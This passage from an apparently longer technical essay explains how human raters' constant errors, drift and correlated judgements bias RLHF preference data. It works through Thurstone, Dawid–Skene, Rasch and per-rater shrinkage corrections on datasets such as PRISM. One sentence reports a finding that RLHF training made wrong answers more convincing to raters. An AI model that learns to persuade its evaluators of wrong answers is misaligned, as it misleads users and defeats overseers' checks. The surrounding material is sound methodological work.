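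Only the first prediction tests the raters directly, and it requires records that AI companies keep private. A company could also produce the other four patterns by deliberately designing a warmer model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but report no measured effect. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and nobody has directly measured the correlation $\rho$ among RLHF raters.

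### Measured drift in annotation

Researchers have measured drift in other labelling work, with mixed results. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers through large numbers of short tasks, such as describing images, and found that the quality of their work stayed consistent. A worker's first few tasks predicted later quality well.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked at 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small images. The task was easy, and only 18 people lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first half of the session and the second. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images did not cause these declines. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, which are the usual safeguard.

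A longer project found a much larger change. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also began giving the same label many times in a row. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. The students spread their work out more in the later batches, some of which coincided with university deadlines, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gaps from the effects of tiredness or other pressures. Measuring agreement also misses any drift that raters share, because three raters who all became harsher together could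 agree as well as before.

Raters can also improve over time. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence in the same 30 texts before and after their main work. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for each technique. Models trained on the later labels did slightly better, which suggests that the annotators had learned something. Correcting the later labels to match the earlier ones would have removed that improvement.

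A rater's state can also change from one item to the next. A weak essay might make the next one look better (contrast) or pull its score down (assimilation). *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* finds evidence of assimilation. Showing each rater the items in a different random order keeps these effects from repeatedly favouring the same ones.

### Repeating the same items

To detect drift, developers can give a rater the same items at two different times. If $y_{i1}$ and $y_{i2}$ are the two ratings of item $i$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the rater's constant errors at those times, then

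$$y_{i2} - y_{i1} = (s_2 - s_1) + (e_{i2} - e_{i1}).$$

Subtracting an item's earlier rating from its later one cancels out the item's quality, so the method works without a known answer. If a single rating has a scatter of 0.7 points, the difference between two ratings has a scatter of about 1 point, and averaging the differences over 50 items reduces that to 0.14. Developers could then barely detect a drift of 0.3 points. They could not tell from these items alone whether the earlier or the later standard was better.

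When a rater repeats comparisons, the direction of the changed answers is a better sign of drift than their number. If a rater reverses 20 of 100 choices, ten towards the longer response and ten towards the shorter, the reversals look like scatter. If 18 of the 20 go towards the longer response, the rater's taste has probably changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons that they repeated after three days. That figure alone is not evidence of drift, because people with no real preference will also change their answers.

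There must also be enough repeats to detect a drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether sentences from research papers were annoying, and each saw 80 of them again without being told. One of them called 5.6% of one group of sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Only two of that person's 80 repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few to confirm a drift. Because the sentences came in random order, the new sentences could also be used to check for drift, and there were more of them.

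Developers should keep the reference items fixed, hide them among ordinary work and leave enough time between repeats for raters to forget their answers. The items should include the kinds of prompt most likely to reveal a problem, since a change that affects only conversations about grief could be hard to see in an average taken mostly over factual questions. If many raters shift at once, developers can check whether the instructions changed at the same time. They can also give the items to a new, randomly chosen group of raters each time. If only the experienced raters' answers shift, the cause is more likely to be the work itself than something that affected everyone.

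## Statistical models of raters

Giving one rater the same items twice measures that rater's drift. To correct a whole dataset, developers need a model that estimates many raters' errors at once, together with the quality of what they judged. Astronomers usually combined readings by least squares, which in its simplest form had no place for such errors. The method chooses the value $m$ that makes

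$$\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$$

as small as possible. For repeated readings of one event, that value is the average. A constant error shifts $m$ and every reading by the same amount, so the fit looks equally good with or without it.

Cattell therefore described constant errors as "entirely beyond the range" of the method. Astronomers could still treat the personal equation as a parameter, by giving each observer an unknown error $c_j$ and fitting all the equations together. If the observers share enough stars, least squares estimates the differences between them, which Bessel had worked out by hand. Any bias common to all the observers remains in the star's estimated position, however many observers take part.

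Cattell also doubted the standard theory of variable errors, which treated each error as the sum of many small, independent disturbances that were equally likely to be positive or negative. He pointed out that someone measuring an inch might overestimate it by two inches but could not underestimate it by two. He thought the disturbances "are interdependent and occur in groups". He expected psychologists to be able to measure constant errors, because these depended on fixed conditions of mind and body, though he admitted in a footnote that they were "very inconstant".

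### Judges whose errors move together

In experiments published in 1902, the statistician Karl Pearson tested whether different people's errors were independent by having three observers make the same series of judgements at the same time under identical conditions. Writing in Biometrika (1922), Pearson's son Egon reports a "marked correlation" between the variations in the observers' absolute personal equations. The astronomer Turner refereed the 1902 paper for the Royal Society. In *Referee's report by Herbert Hall Turner* (1901), he called its main point "distinctly new" and expected resistance to it based on the usual theory of errors.

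Because the conditions were identical, something in the room, such as a change in the light, could have affected all three observers alike. The cause makes no difference to anyone who averages their judgements. Add to the earlier model an error $u_i$ that every judge makes on item $i$:

$$x_{ij} = t_i + c_j + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

A confident tone might make one wrong answer look better to every rater, for example, while clumsy wording makes a good answer look worse. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's errors from item to item, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judges' errors. The sum of $n$ judges' errors then has a variance of $n\sigma^2$ from the individual errors, plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their mean:

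$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

Kirstine Smith derived an equivalent formula in the same issue of Biometrika for measurements of brothers and sisters, who resemble each other as correlated judges do. The factor in brackets is the design effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to raters who share working conditions. If a single rating has a scatter of one point and the correlation is 0.3, the formula gives:

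| Judges | Standard error if independent | Standard error if $\rho = 0.3$ | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

Going from 10 to 100 judges reduces the standard error by only a tenth here, compared with two thirds if the judges were independent. However many judges take part, the standard error cannot fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.55 in this case, and the panel is never equivalent to more than $1/\rho$, or 3.3, independent judges.

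The correlation $\rho$ is hard to measure in preference data. Karl Pearson could measure it because he knew the true values and could calculate each observer's errors. Two raters' scores will be correlated simply because some responses are better than others, and without knowing the true quality $t_i$, developers cannot separate it from the shared error $u_i$. The correlation also omits any constant error that raters share. If two observers are both 0.2 seconds late for every star, their errors may have no correlation, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their averages.

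Egon Pearson applied the same reasoning to one person's successive judgements. He wrote judgement number $t$ in session $p$ as

$$y_{pt} = \phi_p + f_p(t) + Y_{pt},$$

where $\phi_p$ changes slowly from session to session, $f_p(t)$ is a change within the session, perhaps from tiredness, and $Y_{pt}$ is the remainder. To measure these parts he made thousands of judgements himself. In one experiment he marked the point a third of the way along a 7.53-inch line 1,260 times, in 20 sittings of 63, at a rate of about one every five seconds. His marks shifted in the same direction both between sittings and within them.

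In another experiment, he tried to estimate ten seconds without counting. He found himself picturing the second hand of a watch, which sometimes seemed to stop or go backwards, and his estimates became more scattered as the experiment went on. He was not an ideal subject, because in the line experiments he sometimes measured one batch of marks before making the next, and he admitted that remembering a large error would almost certainly have influenced him.

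Even the remainders could be correlated from one judgement to the next. Egon Pearson pointed to a series of 63 judgements in which many runs of ten had averages much further from the overall average than the usual formula predicts. Ten ratings someone makes in a row can therefore contain less information than ten from different days.

### From lifted weights to preferences

Cattell and his colleague Fullerton used lifted weights to test whether perception has a threshold, which Peirce and Jastrow had questioned. In 3,000 trials, their observers were unsure which weight was heavier 23% of the time, but their guesses in those cases were right 62.5% of the time. Cattell concluded that there was no threshold and that the probability of a correct judgement rises continuously with the difference between the weights.

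In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this relation in reverse, taking how often people prefer one thing to another and calculating how far apart the two are. This method could measure qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone assumed that a judge forms an impression of a sample's quality each time they look at it, and that these impressions vary from one occasion to the next in a normal distribution. The impressions of sample 1 have average $S_1$ and spread $\sigma_1$, and those of sample 2 have average $S_2$ and spread $\sigma_2$. The judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

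The difference between the two impressions has an average of $S_1 - S_2$, and its standard deviation depends on both spreads and on the correlation $\rho_{12}$ between the impressions. If sample 1 wins a proportion $p$ of the comparisons, let $x_{12}$ be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $p$ on the normal curve. Then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

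In the simplest case, both spreads equal 1 and the impressions are independent, so the square root is 1.41. If sample 1 wins 73% of the time, $x_{12}$ is 0.61 and the samples are 0.87 units apart. Replacing the normal curve in this case with the logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model. Its units are different, so the same two samples are about one unit apart.

A judge in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual. That makes the correlation $\rho_{12}$ between the two impressions positive and helps the comparison, because the shared part cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 and a gap of 0.87 units, sample 1 would win 81% of the time instead of 73%. Correlation between judges, however, makes an average of their scores less accurate, because averaging does not cancel the errors they share. Thurstone also described a contrast effect, in which one excellent sample makes the other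 look worse. This makes $\rho_{12}$ negative and exaggerates the apparent gap.

Thurstone had to limit the number of unknowns. If every pair of samples had its own correlation, each new comparison would add an unknown along with its equation, and the equations could not be solved. If all pairs share one correlation, five samples are enough. Their ten pairs supply ten equations for nine unknowns: four scale values, four spreads and the correlation. The fifth sample's scale value and spread are not unknowns because they set the zero point and the unit.

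Thurstone's law of comparative judgment ideally describes one person who compares each pair several hundred times. To apply it to many people who each compare a pair once, Thurstone had to assume that a group's impressions also follow a normal curve. He thought this was safe for handwriting as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". He later tried the law on people's preferences among nationalities in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, intending this as "a rather severe test".

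Raters can be split in the same way. Suppose 60% of them always prefer longer responses and 40% always prefer shorter ones. Then 60% will choose a long response over a medium one, and 60% will choose the medium one over a short one. Thurstone's model places the responses in each of these pairs 0.36 units apart. The long and short responses should therefore be 0.72 units apart, and the long one should win 69% of the time, but it wins only 60%. Developers can look for such mismatches, much as Bessel could check whether differences between observers added up around a closed loop. But they need data on all three pairs, and a mismatch does not show which raters belong to which group.

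### Error rates without an answer key

Thurstone's model has parameters for the samples and the pairs but none for individual judges. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave each judge a set of error rates. They were interested in patients' records, where observations contain mistakes and the true answer may not be known. Their method estimates the judges' error rates and the true answers together.

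Each item has an unknown true class, and each judge has a table of the probabilities of giving each label to an item of each class. With only two classes, right and wrong, the table reduces to judge $j$'s false approval rate $\alpha_j$ and false rejection rate $\beta_j$. The estimation alternates between two steps, which are also described in *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, Toloka's documentation for a program that combines crowd workers' labels. The first step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each class for every item, and the second uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates.

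For the step that classifies the items, let $\pi$ be the current estimate of the share of answers that are right. For each answer, calculate

$$R_i = \pi \prod_{\text{approving}} (1-\beta_j) \prod_{\text{rejecting}} \beta_j, \qquad W_i = (1-\pi) \prod_{\text{approving}} \alpha_j \prod_{\text{rejecting}} (1-\alpha_j).$$

The products run over the raters who approved the answer and those who rejected it. The probability that the answer is right is $R_i/(R_i + W_i)$. Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent given the true class.

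As an example, suppose three raters judge 2,000 answers, half of which are right. All three reject 10% of the right answers. Rater A approves 10% of the wrong ones, but B and C each approve 40%. If their errors are independent and the counts match these rates exactly, the verdicts look like this:

| Verdicts | Answers | Actually right | Majority vote | Final estimated probability of being right |
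|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 745 | 729 | Right | 98% |
| A and one other approve | 210 | 162 | Right | 77% |
| B and C approve, A rejects | 225 | 81 | Right | 36% |
| Only A approves | 45 | 9 | Wrong | 20% |
| Only B or only C approves | 450 | 18 | Wrong | 4% |
| All three reject | 325 | 1 | Wrong | 0.3% |

The program is not given the number of right answers, but it can start from the majority vote, which accepts 1,180 answers and rejects 820. Measured against that vote, A rejected 225 of the 1,180 accepted answers, a false rejection rate of 19%, and approved 45 of the 820 rejected ones, a false approval rate of 5%. B and C each have a false rejection rate of 9% and a false approval rate of 27%. These rates overstate how strict A is and how careful B and C are, but they suggest that approval from B or C is weaker evidence that an answer is right than approval from A.

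The program next recalculates the probability that each of the 225 answers that B and C approved and A rejected is right. The majority vote treated these answers as certainly right. With the starting rates, $R_i$ is $0.59 \times 0.19 \times 0.91 \times 0.91$, or 0.093, and $W_i$ is $0.41 \times 0.95 \times 0.27 \times 0.27$, or about 0.029, so the probability falls to 76%. Recalculating the error rates lowers it to 68%, and another round to 64%. It eventually settles at 36%, and by then the estimated error rates have reached their true values. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". The final classification makes 173 mistakes, compared with 236 for the majority vote.

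Estimating raters' error rates from their verdicts alone requires at least three raters. If each rater judges answers right or wrong, three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of right answers. Two raters would supply three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three raters, a model with "right" and "wrong" swapped throughout would fit the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote selects the version in which most raters do better than chance, but the data alone do not establish that they do.

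The assumption of independent errors is much harder to satisfy. Suppose five raters judge 1,000 answers. All five approve the 500 right answers and reject 300 wrong answers that sound hesitant. The other 200 wrong answers sound confident, and four raters approve them while the fifth rejects them. Starting from the majority vote, the method will classify 700 answers as right and estimate that four of the raters never make mistakes and that the fifth wrongly rejects 29% of right answers. These estimates fit the data perfectly, but the fifth rater actually made no mistakes and the other four approved 40% of the wrong answers.

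A few known answers may not be enough to correct this. If developers supply the true class for 20 of the 200 confident wrong answers, the estimated false approval rate for the four raters rises only to 20 in 320, or 6%. The method will still accept the other 180, because it treats four approvals as four separate pieces of evidence. Developers would do better to calculate error rates separately for confident and hesitant answers.

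This failure matters for RLHF, since Wen and colleagues needed an answer key to discover that training had made wrong answers more convincing. High agreement among annotators doesn't show that their labels are correct either. If the students who labelled the Setswana tweets had all misread the same ones, a Dawid–Skene analysis would still have given them low error rates. *Some Characteristics of Judgments of Evaluation* states that where no objective measure exists, comparing people's judgements measures their consistency and not their accuracy.

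A judge who uses five labels has an error table with 20 independent entries, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen judgements. The next section explains how shrinkage can help. The basic method also ignores the order of the labels and treats all items in a class as equally difficult.

### Severity as a parameter

The many-facet Rasch model describes each rater with one number, severity, and gives every item its own quality. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The extension adds the severity of whoever marks the answer. For a simple decision to approve or reject, if item $i$ has quality $\theta_i$ and rater $j$ has severity $s_j$, then

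$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - s_j)}}.$$

A lenient rater with severity −0.5 will approve an item of quality 1.0 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 0.82. For a strict rater with severity +0.5, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. Two responses could therefore be equally good even if lenient raters approve one 82% of the time and strict raters approve the other 62% of the time.

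The one-point difference in severity multiplies the odds of approval by $e^1$, or 2.7, for every item, but its effect on the probability depends on the item's quality. At a quality of 4, the lenient rater approves 99% of the time and the strict one 97%. The choice of rater therefore matters most for items near the borderline, and subtracting a flat 20 percentage points would overcorrect the judgements of excellent responses.

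The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the rater's standard in place of the second response. Like Bessel's comparisons, it can determine only how raters differ from one another, and only if shared items link them. Leniency that all raters share will therefore look like higher quality.

The model assumes that each rater has one severity for all items, much as astronomers assumed that each observer had one error for all stars before they found the magnitude equation. A rater who is strict about code and lenient about poetry will get an average severity that is wrong for both. Developers can check for this by comparing the rater's decisions with the model's predictions for each kind of item, or by estimating a separate severity for each kind, which requires more judgements.

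### Ways of combining judgements

Developers often need a single score or label for each item. The simple mean gives every rater equal weight and makes no attempt to correct anyone. The main alternatives do better under particular conditions:

| Rule | What it assumes | When it works better than the simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Most raters are right, and their errors are mostly independent | The labels have no natural order, so an average would be meaningless |
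| Median | More than half of the ratings are sound | A few raters are careless or have reversed the scale |
| Weighting by precision | Raters have no remaining constant errors, and their scatter is known | Some raters are much more erratic than others |
| Model-based correction | The model describes the raters' errors well, and shared items connect the raters | Different raters judged different items and differ in steady ways |

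Suppose five raters give a response 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1, and the last rater has reversed the scale. The mean is 3.6, but the median is still 4. When no rater has made such an error and the ratings follow a normal curve, the median is less precise than the mean. With a large panel, its standard error is about 25% larger, so the median needs about 57% more raters to reach the same precision.

Majority voting becomes more accurate with more raters if each is more likely than not to be right. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78% of the time, and five do so 84% of the time. But on a misleading item that each rater judges correctly only 40% of the time, a panel of 101 is right about 2% of the time. These calculations apply to questions with a right answer, not to votes over values.

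Weighting by precision gives each rater a weight of $1/\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is that rater's scatter. If one rater has a scatter of 0.5 points and another has a scatter of 1, the weights are 4 to 1, and the weighted average has a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.56 for the simple mean. But if the steadier rater scores one point too high on average, the weighted average will be 0.8 points too high, compared with 0.5 for the simple mean.

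Thurstone weighted comparisons by precision too, but he applied the weights to pairs instead of judges. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, a 55–45 split deserves almost nine times as much weight as a 99–1 split. A near-unanimous split is good evidence about which sample is better but poor evidence about how much better, because a change from 99% to 98% moves the estimated gap about ten times as much as a change from 55% to 54%.

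Model-based correction is most useful when raters have judged different items, because it can separate a strict rater from a weak set of responses. If every rater judges every item, subtracting each rater's constant error changes all the items' averages by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The correction can do harm if developers estimate it from very few judgements.

When most raters share an error, more elaborate ways of combining ratings can be less accurate than the simple mean. Suppose a response deserves a 3, but three of five raters add a point because it sounds confident. The ratings are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The mean is 3.6, while both the median and the most common rating are 4. If developers give more weight to raters who usually agree with the group, the average moves further towards 4. Developers can avoid rewarding agreement for its own sake by estimating the weights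 from items with known answers, but only if those items include confident responses that deserve low scores.

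## Correcting each rater's use of a rating scale

Bessel could convert Walbeck's readings to his own standard by subtracting 1.041 seconds from each. For a rater whose scores run 12 points above everyone else's, subtracting 12 points may not be enough, because raters differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in how generous they are. Many have also judged too few responses for anyone to measure either habit well. Raj's method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS), is designed for both problems. It fits a straight line to each rater's scores, then pulls, or "shrinks", that line towards the average rater's, more strongly when the rater has given few ratings.

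### The PRISM ratings

Raj tested PEBS mainly on PRISM, a public dataset that links every rating to an anonymous code for the person who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts, some about everyday matters and others about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at a time.

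The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own views. One person's 60 could therefore mean the same as another's 80, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Participants also wrote different prompts, so they rarely rated the same response, as if astronomers had each timed different stars.

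### A line for each rater

PEBS starts with an ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's comparisons pooled together. Raj's picked the preferred response 64% of the time for people whose comparisons it had not been trained on. If $r_i$ is the model's score for response $i$, the rating from rater $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = a_j r_i + c_j + e_{ij}.$$

The offset $c_j$ corresponds to an astronomer's constant error, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The new term is the slope $a_j$, the number of points by which the rater's score rises when the reward rises by one unit. A rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 50 will tend to give 30, 50 and 70 to responses with rewards of −1, 0 and 1. A rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 65 will tend to give them 60, 65 and 70.

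Raj next fits a line to each person's ratings by least squares. The reward scores put different responses on one scale, but they don't replace the missing shared stars for estimating the offset. Raj measures each reward score from the average of the responses that rater saw, so the fitted offset is just the rater's average rating. Someone who received poor answers will therefore look like a harsh rater.

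In PRISM this could be due to more than chance. Kirk and colleagues found that participants scored refusals much lower, and that the subjects they raised depended partly on who they were. A participant who kept choosing subjects that models refuse to discuss could end up with a low average without being strict. The average would still help predict that participant's next rating, but it would be a less reliable measure of their strictness.

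### How far to trust an offset

An average of a few ratings can be high by chance. If the noise in one rating has variance $\sigma^2$, the offset estimated from $n$ ratings has a sampling variance of $V = \sigma^2/n$. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the raters' true offsets. PEBS multiplies the rater's apparent departure from the average by the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}.$$

Suppose the true offsets have a variance of 100, the noise in each rating has a variance of 400, and a rater has given five ratings. Then $V = 400/5 = 80$ and $w = 100/180$, or about 0.56. If the rater's average is 12 points above the group's, the method corrects by 6.7 points and attributes the other 5.3 to chance.

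Raj estimates $\tau^2$, which isn't known in advance, from the raters' averages. These vary both because raters differ and because each average is noisy, so Raj subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted offsets. If the fitted offsets had a variance of 180 and the average $V$ was 80, the estimate would be 100.

This weight minimizes the expected squared error of the correction, which is $w^2V + (1-w)^2\tau^2$. The first part comes from trusting a noisy average and the second from ignoring a real difference. With the same variances as before, leaving the offset uncorrected gives a typical error of 10 points. The alternatives compare as follows:

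| Ratings from the rater | Weight | Correction for an apparent offset of 12 | Typical error after full correction | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With fewer than four ratings, a full correction does more harm than none. With 100, shrinkage makes almost no difference.

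For PRISM, Raj estimates an offset variance of 115.7 and a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points. Each rater in the analysis gave between 6 and 144 ratings, so the weight ranges from about 0.56 to 0.97. PEBS shrinks the slopes in the same way. A slope's sampling variance is $\sigma^2/(n\operatorname{Var}(r))$, where $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward scores for the responses that person rated. If those responses all scored about the same, the slope estimate will be imprecise even with many ratings.

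Shrinkage can also stabilize the error rates estimated in a Dawid–Skene analysis. Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters, and a new rater approves four of the first five wrong answers they see. The sampling variance is about $0.3 \times 0.7/5 = 0.042$ and the variance between raters is 0.01, so the new rater's own rate gets a weight of 0.19. Their estimated error rate is then about 40%, compared with 80% without shrinkage.

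### What the correction achieved

Raj fitted the lines to four fifths of each person's ratings and used them to predict the remaining fifth, repeating this until every rating had been predicted once. The table gives the average root-mean-square error for 1,394 raters:

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
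| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line for everybody. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the benefit came from treating raters separately. Offsets with shrinkage reduced it by 7.46% by themselves, while slopes alone reduced it by only 0.74%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, as one would expect if an offset is just a person's average rating. The remaining error of 23 points out of 100 is still large, and how generous people are does little to predict which particular answers they will like.

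The random split may also overstate the method's benefit, because ratings from the same conversation can fall on both sides of the split. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%, which is probably the better estimate of how well a correction carries over to a new topic. On the same test, *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalized reward model that groups users with similar preferences, achieved 8.13%, though it needs extra computation each time it scores a response.

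In another test, Raj fitted the lines to each person's earlier ratings and used them to predict the later ones. The improvement was 7.55%, so the raters' habits did not change much in between. But PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, including a survey, so the test mostly measures stability within a single sitting, whereas Rogers's personal equation changed over days and months.

PEBS needs about five ratings from a person before it beats a common line for all raters. Separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to break even. At around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the common line, although in theory the best weight never increases the expected error. This is probably because the method has to estimate the variances and fit a slope as well as an offset, and three ratings are very few for that. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

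Even above that threshold, the correction does not help everyone. PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%). Some of these cases will be chance, but shrinkage also predictably undercorrects raters who really are unusual. With the variances from the worked example, a rater whose true offset is 30 points and who has given five ratings will be corrected by only 16.7 points on average. If members of a minority tend to give fewer ratings and to differ from the majority, the method will move their estimates furthest towards the majority's. Raj recommends checking separately how the method affects minorities.

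Two people from the same demographic group can use a scale very differently, so correcting by group can't fully replace measuring each person. Raj compared the fitted offsets and slopes with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically reliable, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. Much of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

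### Other datasets and other models

*PluriHarms* is also a cleaner test of PEBS than PRISM, because every participant rated the same prompts, so differences between their averages had to come from the people. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with child trafficking. Even with these fixed points, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. Unlike in PRISM, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse. On OASST2, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, the improvement was only 1.21%.

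The method failed on MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula uses the estimated variances from a small pilot to predict how much the method will improve results. Its predictions were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets, but for MultiPref it predicted an improvement of 17.96% and the actual improvement was 0.47%. Raj's explanation is that the method assumes normal distributions, and answers on a short scale do not follow one.

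Some larger failures occurred on HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses. It does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria as if they were five people. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for one base model, Phi-3, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures the reward model gave nearly the same score to every response, which makes a slope very hard to estimate. On PRISM and *PluriHarms*, where the raters were real people, PEBS gave an improvement with all three base models tried. The HelpSteer2 failures are therefore weak evidence against correcting human raters, but developers should check that their reward scores vary enough before fitting slopes to them.

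### When a correction can change the order

For a single rater, the difference between the predicted ratings of two responses is

$$(a_j r_A + c_j) - (a_j r_B + c_j) = a_j(r_A - r_B).$$

Correcting for a rater's offset and slope doesn't change which of two responses the rater is predicted to prefer, as long as the slope is positive. The offset cancels when one predicted rating is subtracted from the other, and a positive slope doesn't change the sign of the difference. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0. A rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 50 is predicted to give them 70 and 50, while a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 65 is predicted to give them 70 and 65, so both prefer A. On PRISM, the reward model predicted the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both with and without PEBS. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage.

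Correcting the ratings can reverse the order of two responses if different people rated them. Suppose a strict rater gives response A 60 points and a generous rater gives response B 70. If the strict rater's estimated offset is 10 points below the average and the generous rater's is 10 points above it, the corrected ratings are 70 for A and 60 for B.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings from 15 people who had scored news summaries on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models. By simple averages, T5 scored highest among the language models, between the summaries written by people and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. After a many-facet Rasch model had adjusted for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained with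 human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of these two had received many of its ratings from an unusually strict person who kept to the middle of the scale.

They call the result a proof of concept. It shows that a correction can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is right. Many summaries had only one rater, and they fitted the model separately for each source, so the sources may not be on the same scale.

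Assigning work to raters in a better way can make much of the correction unnecessary. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate repeated evaluations of translation systems. They measured the chance that a repeat would preserve every significant difference found in the first evaluation. For English to German, having the same person rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled that chance, compared with assigning translations freely.

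They also tested z-scores, a simpler correction that subtracts a rater's average and divides by the standard deviation of that rater's scores:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j}{\operatorname{SD}_j}.$$

Z-scores helped most when different people had rated different systems, or when a few people had done most of the work. Z-scores have the same weakness as PRISM's offsets. If one rater sees only the best system and another only the worst, both will have an average z-score of zero, and the difference between the systems will disappear.

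### Effects on training

Offsets directly affect a reward model trained to predict ratings. If strict raters happened to score most of the medical answers, the model could learn that medical answers are worse. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on evaluating edited images, corrects for differences in scale use before training. It replaces each score with its percentile among that rater's scores, averages the percentiles across raters and converts the result to a position on a normal curve. Suppose one rater gives the top score to 60% of items and another to only 5%. The midpoints of those groups are the 70th and 97.5th percentiles, so the first rater's top score counts as 0.52 standard deviations above average and the second's as 1.96. This method can correct differences between raters that a linear adjustment would fit badly, but it again assumes that the raters saw equally good material.

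Scale use can also affect training on comparisons when raters state how strongly they prefer a response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced a version of Bradley–Terry training that multiplies each comparison's loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on a standard benchmark, compared with 91.5 when training ignored the strengths, so the strengths contain useful information. But a rater who habitually chooses "much better" can have up to three times the influence of a rater with the same opinions who chooses "slightly better".

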